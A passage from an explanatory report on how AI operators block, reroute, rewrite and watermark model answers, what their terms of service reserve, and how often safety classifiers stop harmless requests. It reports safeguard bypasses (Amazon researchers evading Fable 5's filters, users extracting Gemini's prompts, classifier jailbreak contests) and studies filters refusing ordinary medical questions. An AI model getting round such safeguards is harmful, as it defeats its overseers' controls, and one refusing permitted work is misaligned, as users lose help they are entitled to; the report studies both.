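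The developer's software receives a marker at the point where one model takes over from another, but the user sees it only if the application displays it. For about an hour after this fallback, Anthropic may send further requests in the same conversation straight to the second model. Those answers carry no marker because no model declined the requests. An application that looks only for the marker would notify the user of the first switch but not that the later answers also came from the second model. To detect those, it has to check the model's name or the usage record that comes with each answer.

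Anthropic has made one kind of switch easier to see. In June, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) described a retry before the first word of a streamed answer as "invisible", although the usage record still showed it. The current system puts a marker at the start of the answer.

OpenAI was at first less consistent about telling users when it switched models. *Cyber Safety* describes how OpenAI sent suspicious cybersecurity requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. When OpenAI published that guidance, only a test version of one Codex program showed users a notice about the switch, and the others were due to follow within days. For GPT-5.6, Codex may offer a faster, less capable model while a safety check runs, but it switches through this option only if the user accepts.

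### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI had already used a less visible kind of switch in ChatGPT. On 2 September 2025, it announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer on a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) stated that this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently. The replacement could therefore be more capable than the model the user chose, whereas Anthropic's fallback model is usually weaker.

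Users found the system later that month. According to lex-au's self-published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, they found it through technical data from ChatGPT that named an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI was testing a router that could switch models for a single message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which, as The Decoder pointed out, covers much more than acute distress.

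Many of the complaints came from paying ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o or another model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they couldn't turn the routing off or easily tell when a switch had happened. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater".

Asking ChatGPT which model had written an answer was a poor substitute for a label, because users had to suspect a switch before they would ask. The router also chose a model for each message separately, so the question might go to a different model from the one that wrote the answer.

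OpenAI soon changed which model received sensitive conversations. Its *Model Release Notes* for 3 October 2025 report that it had trained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did. Sensitive conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected automatic switching or a model without extended reasoning. OpenAI retired both GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the users who had wanted GPT-4o back could no longer use it there.

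It's unclear whether ChatGPT still switches models in such conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) covers the same problem without mentioning routing. It describes extra training and "safety summaries", short notes about worrying things a user said in earlier chats. In rare cases of serious risk, ChatGPT can use a summary when it answers a later question, so a message that looks ordinary by itself might get a more cautious reply.

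### Rewriting a request before making an image

An operator can also change the output indirectly, by rewriting the user's request before generation. The user receives exactly what the model made, but the model worked from the rewritten request.

The best-known example is DALL-E 3, the image model that OpenAI released in 2023. ChatGPT expanded a short request into a detailed description and passed that to the image model. This often improved the picture, but it was also a safety measure. According to OpenAI's technical report on the model, the rewriting removed the names of public figures, made branded objects generic and gave people specific attributes. "A photo of a nurse" could become a paragraph that specified the nurse's age, ethnicity and clothes.

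Developers who used DALL-E 3 directly couldn't switch off its prompt rewriting, but they received the revised prompt with the image and could compare it with the original. Their users could do the same only if the application showed them the revised prompt.

Hidden changes of this kind went badly wrong in Google's Gemini. In February 2024, people who asked it for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or the founders of the United States received images of people of various races. Some users got Gemini to show them prompts with ethnic descriptions added, although a chatbot's account of its own instructions is weak evidence. Google paused the generation of images of people within days. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior executive, said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

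Users noticed the change because they knew what the soldiers should have looked like. It would have been much harder to notice in a picture of "a teacher", where no particular appearance is correct.

Both products have changed since then. Google began restoring images of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, and ChatGPT replaced DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's built-in image generation in March 2025. Rewriting has continued in Microsoft's prompt transformation policy and, briefly, in Anthropic's hidden limits on AI-development requests.

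### Watermarking, a change to every answer

A text watermark is a borderline case of changing an answer, because it affects the wording but is meant to preserve the meaning. It applies to harmless answers as well as risky ones. Anthropic announced a text watermark for Claude in August 2026 to meet a European Union requirement to mark AI-generated content.

A language model often has several good options for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number ordinarily determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead.

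A simplified version shows how this leaves a trace. Suppose the two words are equally likely, and the key turns the preceding words into a number between 0 and 1. The model writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.5 and "grey" otherwise. For example, "today was cold and" might give 0.31, so the model writes "overcast", while "the sea looked flat and" might give 0.82, so it writes "grey". Each word still appears about half the time, and a reader sees nothing unusual.

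Someone with the key can calculate the same numbers and check whether the words match. A person who has never used Claude would match about half of these choices by luck. The chance of matching all 20 by luck is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If somebody rewrote ten of the 20 choices, about five of those would still match by luck, for a total of 15. Chance alone produces 15 or more matches about 2% of the time, so the evidence would be much weaker but still useful. This is why the watermark can survive light editing but doesn't work well on short passages.

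The watermark roughly preserves the odds when some words are likelier than others. In an example from Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, the key still selects a word with a 70% chance about 70% of the time. If only one word will do, as in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, the watermark has no effect. Code carries less of the watermark than prose because it allows fewer choices, since a different term could break the program.

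Anthropic bases its claim that watermarking doesn't reduce quality on its own tests and on work by Google DeepMind, which developed the underlying method, SynthID-Text. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on watermarked and unwatermarked answers. In a controlled study, people who compared the two kinds of answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

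404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that the judges were mostly people who ask AI to write for them, rather than people who care about writing. That is a fair criticism of the thumbs-up test, which would probably miss a slightly worse choice of adjective. The watermark's design is a better argument for Anthropic. If the key picks each word as often as a random number would, it has no tendency to pick worse ones. The user also hasn't missed out on an unmarked original, because there are only other wordings that the model might have produced.

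Most of the users' objections concern what happens when they use the text outside Claude. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* summarises interviews with customers who feared trouble with clients, employers or institutions that restrict AI. According to Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026), software engineers worried that code they had only asked Claude to check would look as if Claude had written it.

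That fear seems overstated, because the watermark can only affect words that Claude chooses. A light proofread may change too few words for the mark to be detected, but Claude chooses every word of a translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press release that a person drafted and Claude translated, which could carry the mark. Anthropic accepts that a detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The mark contains nothing that identifies the user.

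Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region, and it has added the mark to many older models. Most users can't check their own text for the watermark. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic limits the detector for now to groups such as regulators, news organisations and researchers, and to businesses that need it to meet their own legal duties. But anyone can check a picture or other file from Claude with a free Anthropic tool that reads the signed label attached to the file.

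### How the changes compare

An answer can go through more than one of these changes. A biology question to Fable might go to Opus 5 instead, which would add a watermark to its reply, and a business's own filter might then replace the names with tags. The user would see the tags, and a notice about the switch to Opus 5 if the application displayed one, but not the watermark.

| Form | What changes | Does the meaning change? | Can the user tell? |
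| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masking | Personal details become tags | Somewhat, since the reader loses who, where or when | Usually, unless the developer hides the tags |
| Stock message | The whole answer | Completely | Usually, but the wording may hide the cause |
| Code-match suppression | A suggestion disappears | The programmer loses that suggestion | Rarely while typing; chat has shown a message |
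| Fallback in Claude's apps | The model that answers | Possibly, and the answer may be less capable | Yes, from a notice and a label |
| ChatGPT's routing in 2025 | The model that answers one message | Possibly, including the tone | Mainly by asking |
| Prompt rewriting | The request, before generation | Often, through added or missing details | Only if the service shows the revised prompt, or the result is plainly wrong |
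| Claude's text watermark | The choice among near-equivalent words | No, by design | Not by reading, and most users have no access to the detector |

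## What rights do operators reserve in their terms?

A user who wants to know whether an operator may block, replace or reword an answer usually has to read several documents. The terms of service are the main contract. A separate usage policy lists what users may not do, and further terms may cover particular features or business customers. A reservation clause is any passage in these documents by which the operator keeps the right to screen, block or alter output.

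An operator's terms may reserve a right expressly, for example by stating that the operator may block outputs, or only imply it. OpenAI, for example, implies that it may have "safety mitigations" by forbidding users to bypass them. The main terms can also leave the subject to a linked policy, as Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) did by making the company's usage policy part of the contract.

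A linked policy can change while the main terms stay the same, so a user who checks only the main terms can miss the change. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026), part of an online archive of companies' terms, OpenAI's January 2026 consumer terms were unchanged on 21 October. OpenAI announced new usage policies that day, and they took effect a month later.

### Anthropic's wording from 2023 to 2026

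Anthropic has rewritten its passage on enforcement at least three times since 2023.

| In force from | What prompts action against a user | What Anthropic may do to the user | What it may do to outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 September 2023 | Anthropic discovers a violation | Warn, adjust safety settings, suspend | Nothing stated, though new settings could affect later answers |
| 6 June 2024 | Anthropic learns of a violation | Throttle, suspend, terminate | Nothing stated |
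| 15 September 2025 | Anthropic learns of a violation | Throttle, suspend, terminate | Block or modify them when inputs violate the policy |
| 12 November 2026 | Anthropic suspects a violation | Warn, throttle, limit, suspend, terminate | Block or limit "certain outputs", with no stated trigger |

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) allowed the company to "adjust the safety settings of your in-product experience". It could do this in response to a user's past behaviour, so the change would have affected later answers rather than the one that caused the problem. Someone who kept asking for phishing emails might have had stricter filtering on all their later requests. Anthropic didn't describe the settings or promise to tell users about a change.

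Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) dropped that right. The company could still throttle a user's access, which usually means slowing or rationing the service, but the enforcement passage didn't mention outputs. Anthropic left that passage unchanged when it later added an exception for some government contracts.

Anthropic's *Usage policy update* announced the next version of the policy in August 2025. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* (2026), captured on 6 March 2026, preserves the wording of the enforcement passage, which now gave Anthropic an express right to "block or modify model outputs".

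The word "modify" is broad enough to cover masking a name, substituting a stock message or deliberately weakening an answer. But the right applied only "when inputs violate our Usage Policy". Read literally, that excludes harmless questions that a classifier blocks by mistake or because they fall inside a safety margin. It also excludes innocent requests that produce harmful answers, even though Anthropic's classifiers check answers as well as requests.

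The sentence included no promise to notify the user. ConductAtlas warns that outputs "can be silently modified", which fairly describes what the wording allowed but isn't evidence that Anthropic was silently modifying outputs at the time.

This version was presumably still in force in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with AI development. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 policies all forbid training a model on Claude's outputs, but none forbids research on language models. A researcher who asked for help with such research probably hadn't violated the policy, so Anthropic would have needed a basis other than this clause for weakening the answer.

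Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* states that its real-time safeguards "may block or limit certain outputs" and that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates this version to 12 November 2026.

This wording better matches how classifiers work, and Anthropic no longer needs a violation to block an answer. Users also have a written statement that a block isn't an accusation, which could matter to an employee whose manager sees a block in a log.

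Anthropic may have conceded little by removing "modify", because it doesn't define "limit". The word could describe a shortened answer, a fallback, or an answer that Anthropic has deliberately weakened. Only a company statement or a dispute would settle which of these it covers.

Anthropic also now need only "suspect" that a user may have broken the rules before acting against an account, where previously it had to "learn" that the user had. A single block doesn't show a violation "by itself", but that wording leaves open whether a series of blocks could give Anthropic grounds for suspicion.

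Under the policy, security researchers and life scientists can apply to verification programmes that adjust the safeguards that could otherwise block their work. The policy offers no equivalent for other users and no appeal against an individual block.

ConductAtlas is useful for dates and captured wording, but a language model writes its summaries and no person reads them. One summary presents throttling as a new penalty in the November 2026 policy, although Anthropic had reserved the right to throttle since 2024.

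### The ban on getting around a block

Operators also forbid users to evade their filters. In 2024, Anthropic banned bypassing its restrictions "for the purposes of instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". Its current policy bans intentionally bypassing or interfering with its guardrails without permission, and mentions harmful outputs only as an example.

The change matters most to people whose harmless requests get blocked. Suppose a nurse asks about a dangerous drug interaction, is blocked, and rewords the question until it passes. The 2024 wording clearly didn't prohibit this, because the nurse's purpose wasn't harmful, but under the current wording it could count as bypassing a guardrail. Anthropic is unlikely to treat it that way, since its help pages suggest editing a flagged message and trying again, but the policy has no exception for it.

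OpenAI's ban is equally general. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list "circumventing our safeguards" among the forbidden uses, with no mention of the user's purpose.

### Anthropic's broader rights in its consumer terms

The "Content Moderation" section of Anthropic's consumer terms effective 8 October 2025 applied only to third-party content. For example, it allowed Anthropic to remove a passage that Claude quoted from a pirated web article, but gave the company no right over sentences that Claude wrote itself.

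A more general clause later in the document probably mattered more. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to "modify, suspend, or discontinue the Services", in whole or in part, at any time and without notice. Answers are part of the service, so the clause could arguably cover almost any change to them, including the hidden limits on Fable 5. The text watermark of August 2026 also needs a general clause like this, because it changes the wording of harmless answers, which clauses about violations would not cover.

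Users can learn very little from the clause because it is so broad that it could also justify a change as minor as a redesigned menu. A customer who read it in 2025 would have had no reason to expect that Anthropic might deliberately make some answers worse.

Under the same terms, users could opt out of having their conversations used for training, but Anthropic would still use material it had flagged for safety review and any conversation on which the user gave feedback. If a user who had opted out clicked the thumbs-down button to complain about a wrongly blocked answer, Anthropic could therefore train on that conversation.

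### OpenAI's American terms

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover consumer use of ChatGPT and DALL·E in the United States and most other countries outside Europe. They do not expressly give OpenAI the right to alter an answer, so its power to do so has to come from several other clauses.

OpenAI's terms allow it to use what users type and receive to "enforce our terms and policies" and to keep its services safe. This clearly permits a classifier to read a conversation. The clause covers the use of content and doesn't list what OpenAI may do to an answer, though it seems natural that OpenAI may also act on what the classifier finds.

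The ban on bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" adds a duty for the user. It shows that screening exists, without describing it.

In its warranty disclaimer, OpenAI doesn't guarantee that content will not be "lost or altered". This limits what a user can claim if something happens to the content, but it doesn't give OpenAI permission to rewrite answers. The phrase appears beside others about security and errors, so it probably refers to damaged or missing data.

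The nearest thing to an express right is in the section on copyright complaints, where OpenAI states that it may "delete or disable content" that it believes violates the terms or that someone alleges is infringing. The first ground, violating the terms, isn't limited to copyright. It could explain why ChatGPT removed a violent story, but a user probably wouldn't think to look for the explanation in that section.

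OpenAI's definition of output also works in its favor. Users own their "Output", which the terms define as what users "receive" from the service. If a filter stops an answer before delivery, the user hasn't received it and has little basis for claiming to own it. Anthropic's 2025 terms defined outputs as the responses its services generate, which would seem to include a blocked answer. But Anthropic didn't promise to deliver every output, so the difference may have no practical effect.

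In its usage policies, OpenAI also reserves "all rights to withhold access" where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. "Access" most naturally means access to the service, but a broader reading could include access to a particular answer.

OpenAI's terms allow users to appeal if they believe the company suspended or closed their account by mistake. Its usage policies also allow appeals against any mistake in "enforcing policy", which might include a wrongly blocked answer.

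### OpenAI's European terms

OpenAI is more direct with users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Its *Europe Terms of Use* include a paragraph headed "Content moderation", which the American terms lack. Under this paragraph, OpenAI uses "automated systems and human review" to find violations and may then "remove or restrict content". The terms define content as both input and output, so OpenAI expressly reserves the right to remove or restrict answers. The paragraph also links to a page about complaints.

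Even this clause, like Anthropic's 2025 wording, doesn't literally cover an answer wrongly flagged as a violation, because it applies when OpenAI becomes "aware of violations". It allows OpenAI to remove or restrict an answer but doesn't mention editing one or sending the question to another model.

The European terms state the power openly elsewhere, and their copyright section is narrower. It allows OpenAI to delete or disable content "alleged to be infringing" but omits the reference to other violations.

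OpenAI also promises European users, but not Americans, that it will use "reasonable skill and care" and act "reasonably and objectively" when it restricts an account. Users in the United Kingdom may be able to sue for breach of contract if OpenAI takes certain actions against their content that the terms don't allow. Those actions could include deleting an answer, if the user could show that OpenAI had no right to delete it.

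The wording on notice also differs slightly between OpenAI's American and European terms. In the American terms, OpenAI promises 30 days' warning of changes "to these Terms" that seriously disadvantage the user. In the European terms, it promises the same warning of "changes that materially adversely impact you", under a heading that covers both the terms and the services. A European user could therefore argue that OpenAI must warn users before it introduces a much stricter filter.

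### The two companies' clauses side by side

| Document | Right to block an answer | Right to alter an answer | Stated trigger | Notice | Appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic usage policy, November 2026 | Express | Unclear: "limit" | None for a block | None promised | None for a block |
| Anthropic consumer terms, October 2025 | Express for third-party content only | Implied by the right to modify the service | Infringement, breach or possible harm, for third-party content | None required for changes to the service | Account suspension or closure |
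| OpenAI American terms, January 2026 | Partly express, in the copyright section | Not express | Belief that content breaks the terms, or an allegation of infringement | None promised for a block | Account suspension or closure |
| OpenAI usage policies, November 2026 | Possibly: "withhold access" | Not express | Reasonable belief that protection requires it | None promised | Mistakes in enforcing policy |
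| OpenAI European terms | Express: "remove or restrict" | Not express | Awareness of a violation | None promised for a block | Complaint procedure and local courts |

None of these documents requires the operator to tell users when a filter has acted on an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore withdraw the notices that Claude and ChatGPT display without changing their terms.

The terms also limit what a user could recover in damages. Suppose a translator outside Europe pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and loses a client because a filter blocked a harmless document. OpenAI excludes lost profits and caps its total liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' payments, whichever is greater, so the translator could claim at most $240. Anthropic's 2025 terms set the cap at six months' payments, or $120 at the same price. Both companies apply these limits only as far as the law allows.

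The European terms are more favorable to private users, but the translator wouldn't benefit, because OpenAI applies an addendum to commercial use with the same exclusion and cap as the American terms.

### What businesses have to pass on

Most businesses that build on Claude or GPT models accept the model provider's terms without negotiating, and then have to make their own users follow them.

Anthropic applies its usage policy to everyone who submits input, including people who use another company's product. Someone who types a question into a bank's assistant built on Claude may therefore be subject to Anthropic's rules without knowing it, because the bank has to disclose that the assistant is an AI but doesn't have to name Claude. Similarly, under Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, a school or teacher accepts the contract, and the usage policy binds both that customer and its users.

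OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement made customers responsible for everything people did through their applications. It barred customers from bypassing OpenAI's safety mitigations or letting their users do so. If a user broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that user's account, and could do so itself if the customer was slow to act.

OpenAI could also "limit or suspend" the customer's own access for legal reasons, after a violation or in a security emergency. It promised to make reasonable efforts to give notice first and, in an emergency, to try to keep the restriction narrow. It makes no such promise to consumers about blocks.

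OpenAI also had to email business customers about any update that "materially reduces" what the service can do, and they could then leave. The current agreement dates from 1 January 2026 and keeps this right, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026). Customers have five business days after the email to give 30 days' notice. A company whose legal research tool stopped answering questions about violent crime could argue that a new filter had materially reduced the service.

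Under the agreement, a business customer owns the output, so it can cut, mask or rewrite an answer before its own users see it. However, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers who use its voice-creation feature from removing the signals that mark synthetic speech as AI-generated.

Editing an answer may still carry a legal risk. OpenAI promises to cover business customers if someone claims that an output infringes intellectual property. The promise lapses if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant filter, which gives businesses a reason to leave OpenAI's screening on. Microsoft's and GitHub's copyright promises give their customers a similar reason. OpenAI's promise also lapses if the output "was modified". Under a literal reading of that term, a clinic that masked patients' names in a summary could lose its protection against a copyright claim unrelated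 to the names.

In ChatGPT Enterprise, administrators appointed by the employer may also access and remove employees' content. OpenAI reserves the right to remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT built by a user, at any time, for any reason and without notice.

### The duty to have a person check

Model providers sometimes require businesses to screen output themselves. In 2023, Anthropic told businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice to have a qualified professional review the content before sending it. The 2024 policy listed seven areas where review was required, including insurance, employment and journalism. In August 2025, Anthropic clarified that the requirement applied to output for consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

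The current policy lists 11 areas, including credit, housing, education and public benefits, but no longer includes journalism. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the recommendation, and must act before it reaches anyone who might rely on it.

Whether a person must review an answer first depends largely on how specific it is. A tax company's assistant can explain directly to a customer how home office deductions work, but a qualified person has to review any advice to claim the deduction before the customer sees it. Decisions entirely in a person's favour can sometimes skip review, where the law allows. For example, an insurer may let Claude approve a claim in full, but a person has to check a reduced payment.

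OpenAI's rules are similar but less detailed. It forbids businesses to offer tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also bans automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, insurance and migration without human review.

These duties give the customer some protection against a bad answer, but little information about how it was handled. Anthropic requires businesses to disclose that AI helped produce the advice, but neither company's usage policy requires them to disclose that a reviewer or filter changed it.

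### Six services compared

The most detailed study of these contracts is *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), from Trinity College Dublin. It examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the French company Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers read the terms as a consumer in the European Union would, using copies archived on 6 November 2025.

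The researchers found 21 relevant documents. They included a linked page only if the company described it as part of the terms, which excluded help pages and OpenAI's privacy policy. A different pair of people then answered the same 59 questions about each service. When the two disagreed, or one found something the other had missed, a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle it.

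The pairs of researchers needed help with 86 of their 354 answers, roughly a quarter, after working through 59 questions about each of six services. Copilot accounted for 24 of these cases, DeepSeek for 23, and Le Chat, whose terms fit on a single page, for only two. The researchers missed this much even with a prepared list of questions, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to do better.

All six companies mentioned automated filtering or detection in their terms, but none gave details of its methods. All could change the service without notice. None accepted liability for outputs, and all made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the rules and liable if an output harmed someone else.

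Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities "unworkable". An answer depends on the model, its training data and the operator's hidden instructions as well as the user's request. The user controls only the request, and can't tell which content might trigger a filter and put the account at risk. The researchers mention the use of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual abuse images of children. The social network X, which Musk also owns, responded that only users were responsible for the outputs.

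The companies' position has some merit, because a person who asks for a false story about a neighbour and publishes it has made two choices that no operator made. But this argument is weaker when the user never wanted the answer. Screening weakens it further, because a company that checks each answer and can stop or change it has more control over the result than its terms suggest.

Pandit and colleagues report a similar finding from an earlier study by Lilian Edwards and colleagues, who examined the terms of 13 AI providers. The study found that the providers unconditionally passed the risks of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content to users. Edwards's team argued that the providers were presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, like websites that host other people's posts. That is hard to reconcile with a service that generates the text and then edits it.

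The six contracts differed more on human involvement and on evading safeguards.

| Service | Mentions human review of content | Offers human review of a suspension or closure | Bans jailbreaking and reverse engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Yes |
| Le Chat | No | No | Yes |

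These entries follow the text of the study, which its summary table appears to contradict. The table has a cross against human moderation for Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, and "N/A" for the other two services. The text reports some human involvement for exactly the four services marked with a cross, so the symbol may be wrong. The contracts also support the text. Anthropic's October 2025 terms refer to "algorithmic and human review", and OpenAI's European terms also mention human review.

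Both contracts mention human review in connection with finding or removing content that breaks the rules. A reviewer could do this days after the user sees an answer, so the mention doesn't mean that a person checks the answer first.

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared terms collected in the same month from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with academic users in mind, and found substantial variation. The Dublin study found less variation on filtering, since all six companies reserved the right to some form of it and none explained it.

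### Reserved rights and actual practice

A company's terms show what it has told customers it may do, but not how often it has done so. Anthropic's clause reserving the right to modify outputs would have read the same whether the company altered one answer in a thousand or none.

A missing clause does not show that a company avoids the practice. OpenAI's American terms have no express clause on switching models mid-conversation, yet ChatGPT was doing that in September 2025. The Dublin researchers left out system cards, help pages and on-screen messages, so even a good explanation of a company's filters in those places would not count in their results.

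Pandit and colleagues recommend that companies state in the contract how much control they have over outputs. That would help customers, but someone would still have to test whether the statement was true, and the terms make such tests risky. OpenAI forbids consumers from extracting output automatically, which rules out the easiest way to test ChatGPT on a large scale. Its usage policies allow "model evaluation and benchmarking" but ban "unsolicited safety testing". A researcher who sent ChatGPT thousands of harmless questions to count how many were wrongly blocked couldn't be sure which of those rules applied.

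## How often does screening stop harmless answers, and what does that cost users?

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The filter stops 990 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it stops are harmful.

Most of the filter's stops are wrong because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of them stops about 10,000 harmless requests in a million. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.05%, it would stop about 500 harmless requests, and two thirds of its stops would be right. But if only ten of the million requests were harmful, the improved filter would be right just 2% of the time. The error rate alone therefore doesn't show whether most blocked users had asked for something harmful.

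### Counting requests and counting sessions

Operators can report the share of requests they stop or the share of sessions that contain a stop, which is usually higher. If each request has a 0.5% chance of a false stop, a user who sends 20 requests in a session has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of at least one.

This assumes that requests are independent, which is rarely true. False stops tend to depend on the subject, and people often stay on one subject for a whole session. Suppose there are 100 sessions of 20 requests each, with ten false stops among the 2,000 requests. The stops would affect nine or ten sessions if they were scattered at random, but only one if they all fell in a single virologist's session. The operator could then report that 1% of sessions were affected, even though the virologist had half their requests stopped and got very little done.

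### Anthropic's figures for Fable 5

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If each session had 20 independent requests, a fallback rate of about 0.26% per request would affect 5% of sessions. Anthropic didn't give a per-request rate, and its session figure includes justified fallbacks.

Fallback rates also vary widely between users, which the average doesn't show. Most biology and chemistry requests triggered a fallback at first, so a biologist could expect one in almost every session, while someone drafting sales emails might never see one.

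The August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing. A student who used to get 20 a week would get about three, if their questions resembled those in the test. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday health and educational questions, such as how to read a lab result. It didn't say what share of biology requests still fell back. Some remaining fallbacks are intentional, because Anthropic still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5. It acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

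The cybersecurity filter became stricter in June. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said this classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often.

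It's debatable how much the public gained from those extra false positives. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack, so blocking the technique in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. But the new classifier may have contributed to the government's decision to lift the controls on 30 June, which restored every user's access to the model.

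### The Constitutional Classifiers papers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of Anthropic's weapons filters that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers built it to withstand a contest that offered attackers up to $15,000, and accepted a high false-positive rate. With better methods and the same rules, the rate fell to about 1.74%.

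The researchers then trained a version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It did much worse on chemistry questions, with a false-positive rate of 1.5% on easy ones and 26% on hard ones. A filter that rarely affects most users can therefore still seriously hinder chemists.

The 2026 system flagged 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier figure of 0.38%, but that was a share of conversations, not requests. If each conversation had eight independent requests, flagging 0.05% of requests would mean flagging about 0.4% of conversations. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the previous design flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system reduced flags by just under a third.

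An intermediate design flagged even fewer requests, at 0.036%. The final system flags about 14 more in every 100,000 but is supposed to protect better. Testers found one serious way around it in roughly 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the intermediate design. At the intermediate design's rate, they would have expected to find one or two in 198,000 attempts, so this result is weak evidence that the final system is safer.

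The saving in computing power is much clearer. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which a company would presumably recover through its prices. The 2026 system uses 3.5% of the computing power of the design it replaced. If that design added about as much to the cost as the 2025 classifiers did, screening now adds less than 1%.

None of these production figures is a false-positive rate, because they count all stops, including correct ones. A filter that stops 0.05% of requests will stop 500 in a million. If 400 of those were attempts to get help with a weapon, 20% of the stops were mistakes, but if only ten were, 98% were mistakes.

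### Independent tests on medical questions

Outside researchers can avoid this problem by sending a filter only questions they know are harmless. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) did roughly this in July in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They ran Fable 5 on eight sets of medical questions and recorded refusals separately from wrong answers.

| Questions | Stopped | Share |
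| --- | --- | --- |
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Medical research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Specialist board exams, text only (MedXpertQA) | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Specialist board exams, with images (MedXpertQA MM) | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |
| Tissue images (PathVQA) | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |

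Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in the text-only tests. The questions that Fable 5 got wrong or didn't answer weren't especially hard. On the licensing exam, the other three models all answered 83% of them correctly.

The rare-disease prompt asked the model to act as a clinical decision support system. To test whether this wording caused the refusals, the researchers removed it and reran the 1,115 refused cases. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them. The paper attributes its breakdown by source to the first run, but the figures add up to 1,011, so they seem to describe the second. Refusal rates ranged from 99.7% in a collection dominated by severe childhood metabolic disorders to 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. The filter could also be inconsistent. Of three cases of Marfan syndrome, a connective tissue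 disorder, the model answered two and refused the third.

Okonkwo and colleagues took the filter's stated purpose to be blocking research that could help someone make a weapon, and they considered these refusals well outside it. But the filter was still set to catch most biology requests, so it was largely working as intended. The researchers were also puzzled that none of the refused questions went to Opus 4.8. This probably happened because they called the model directly without setting up fallback.

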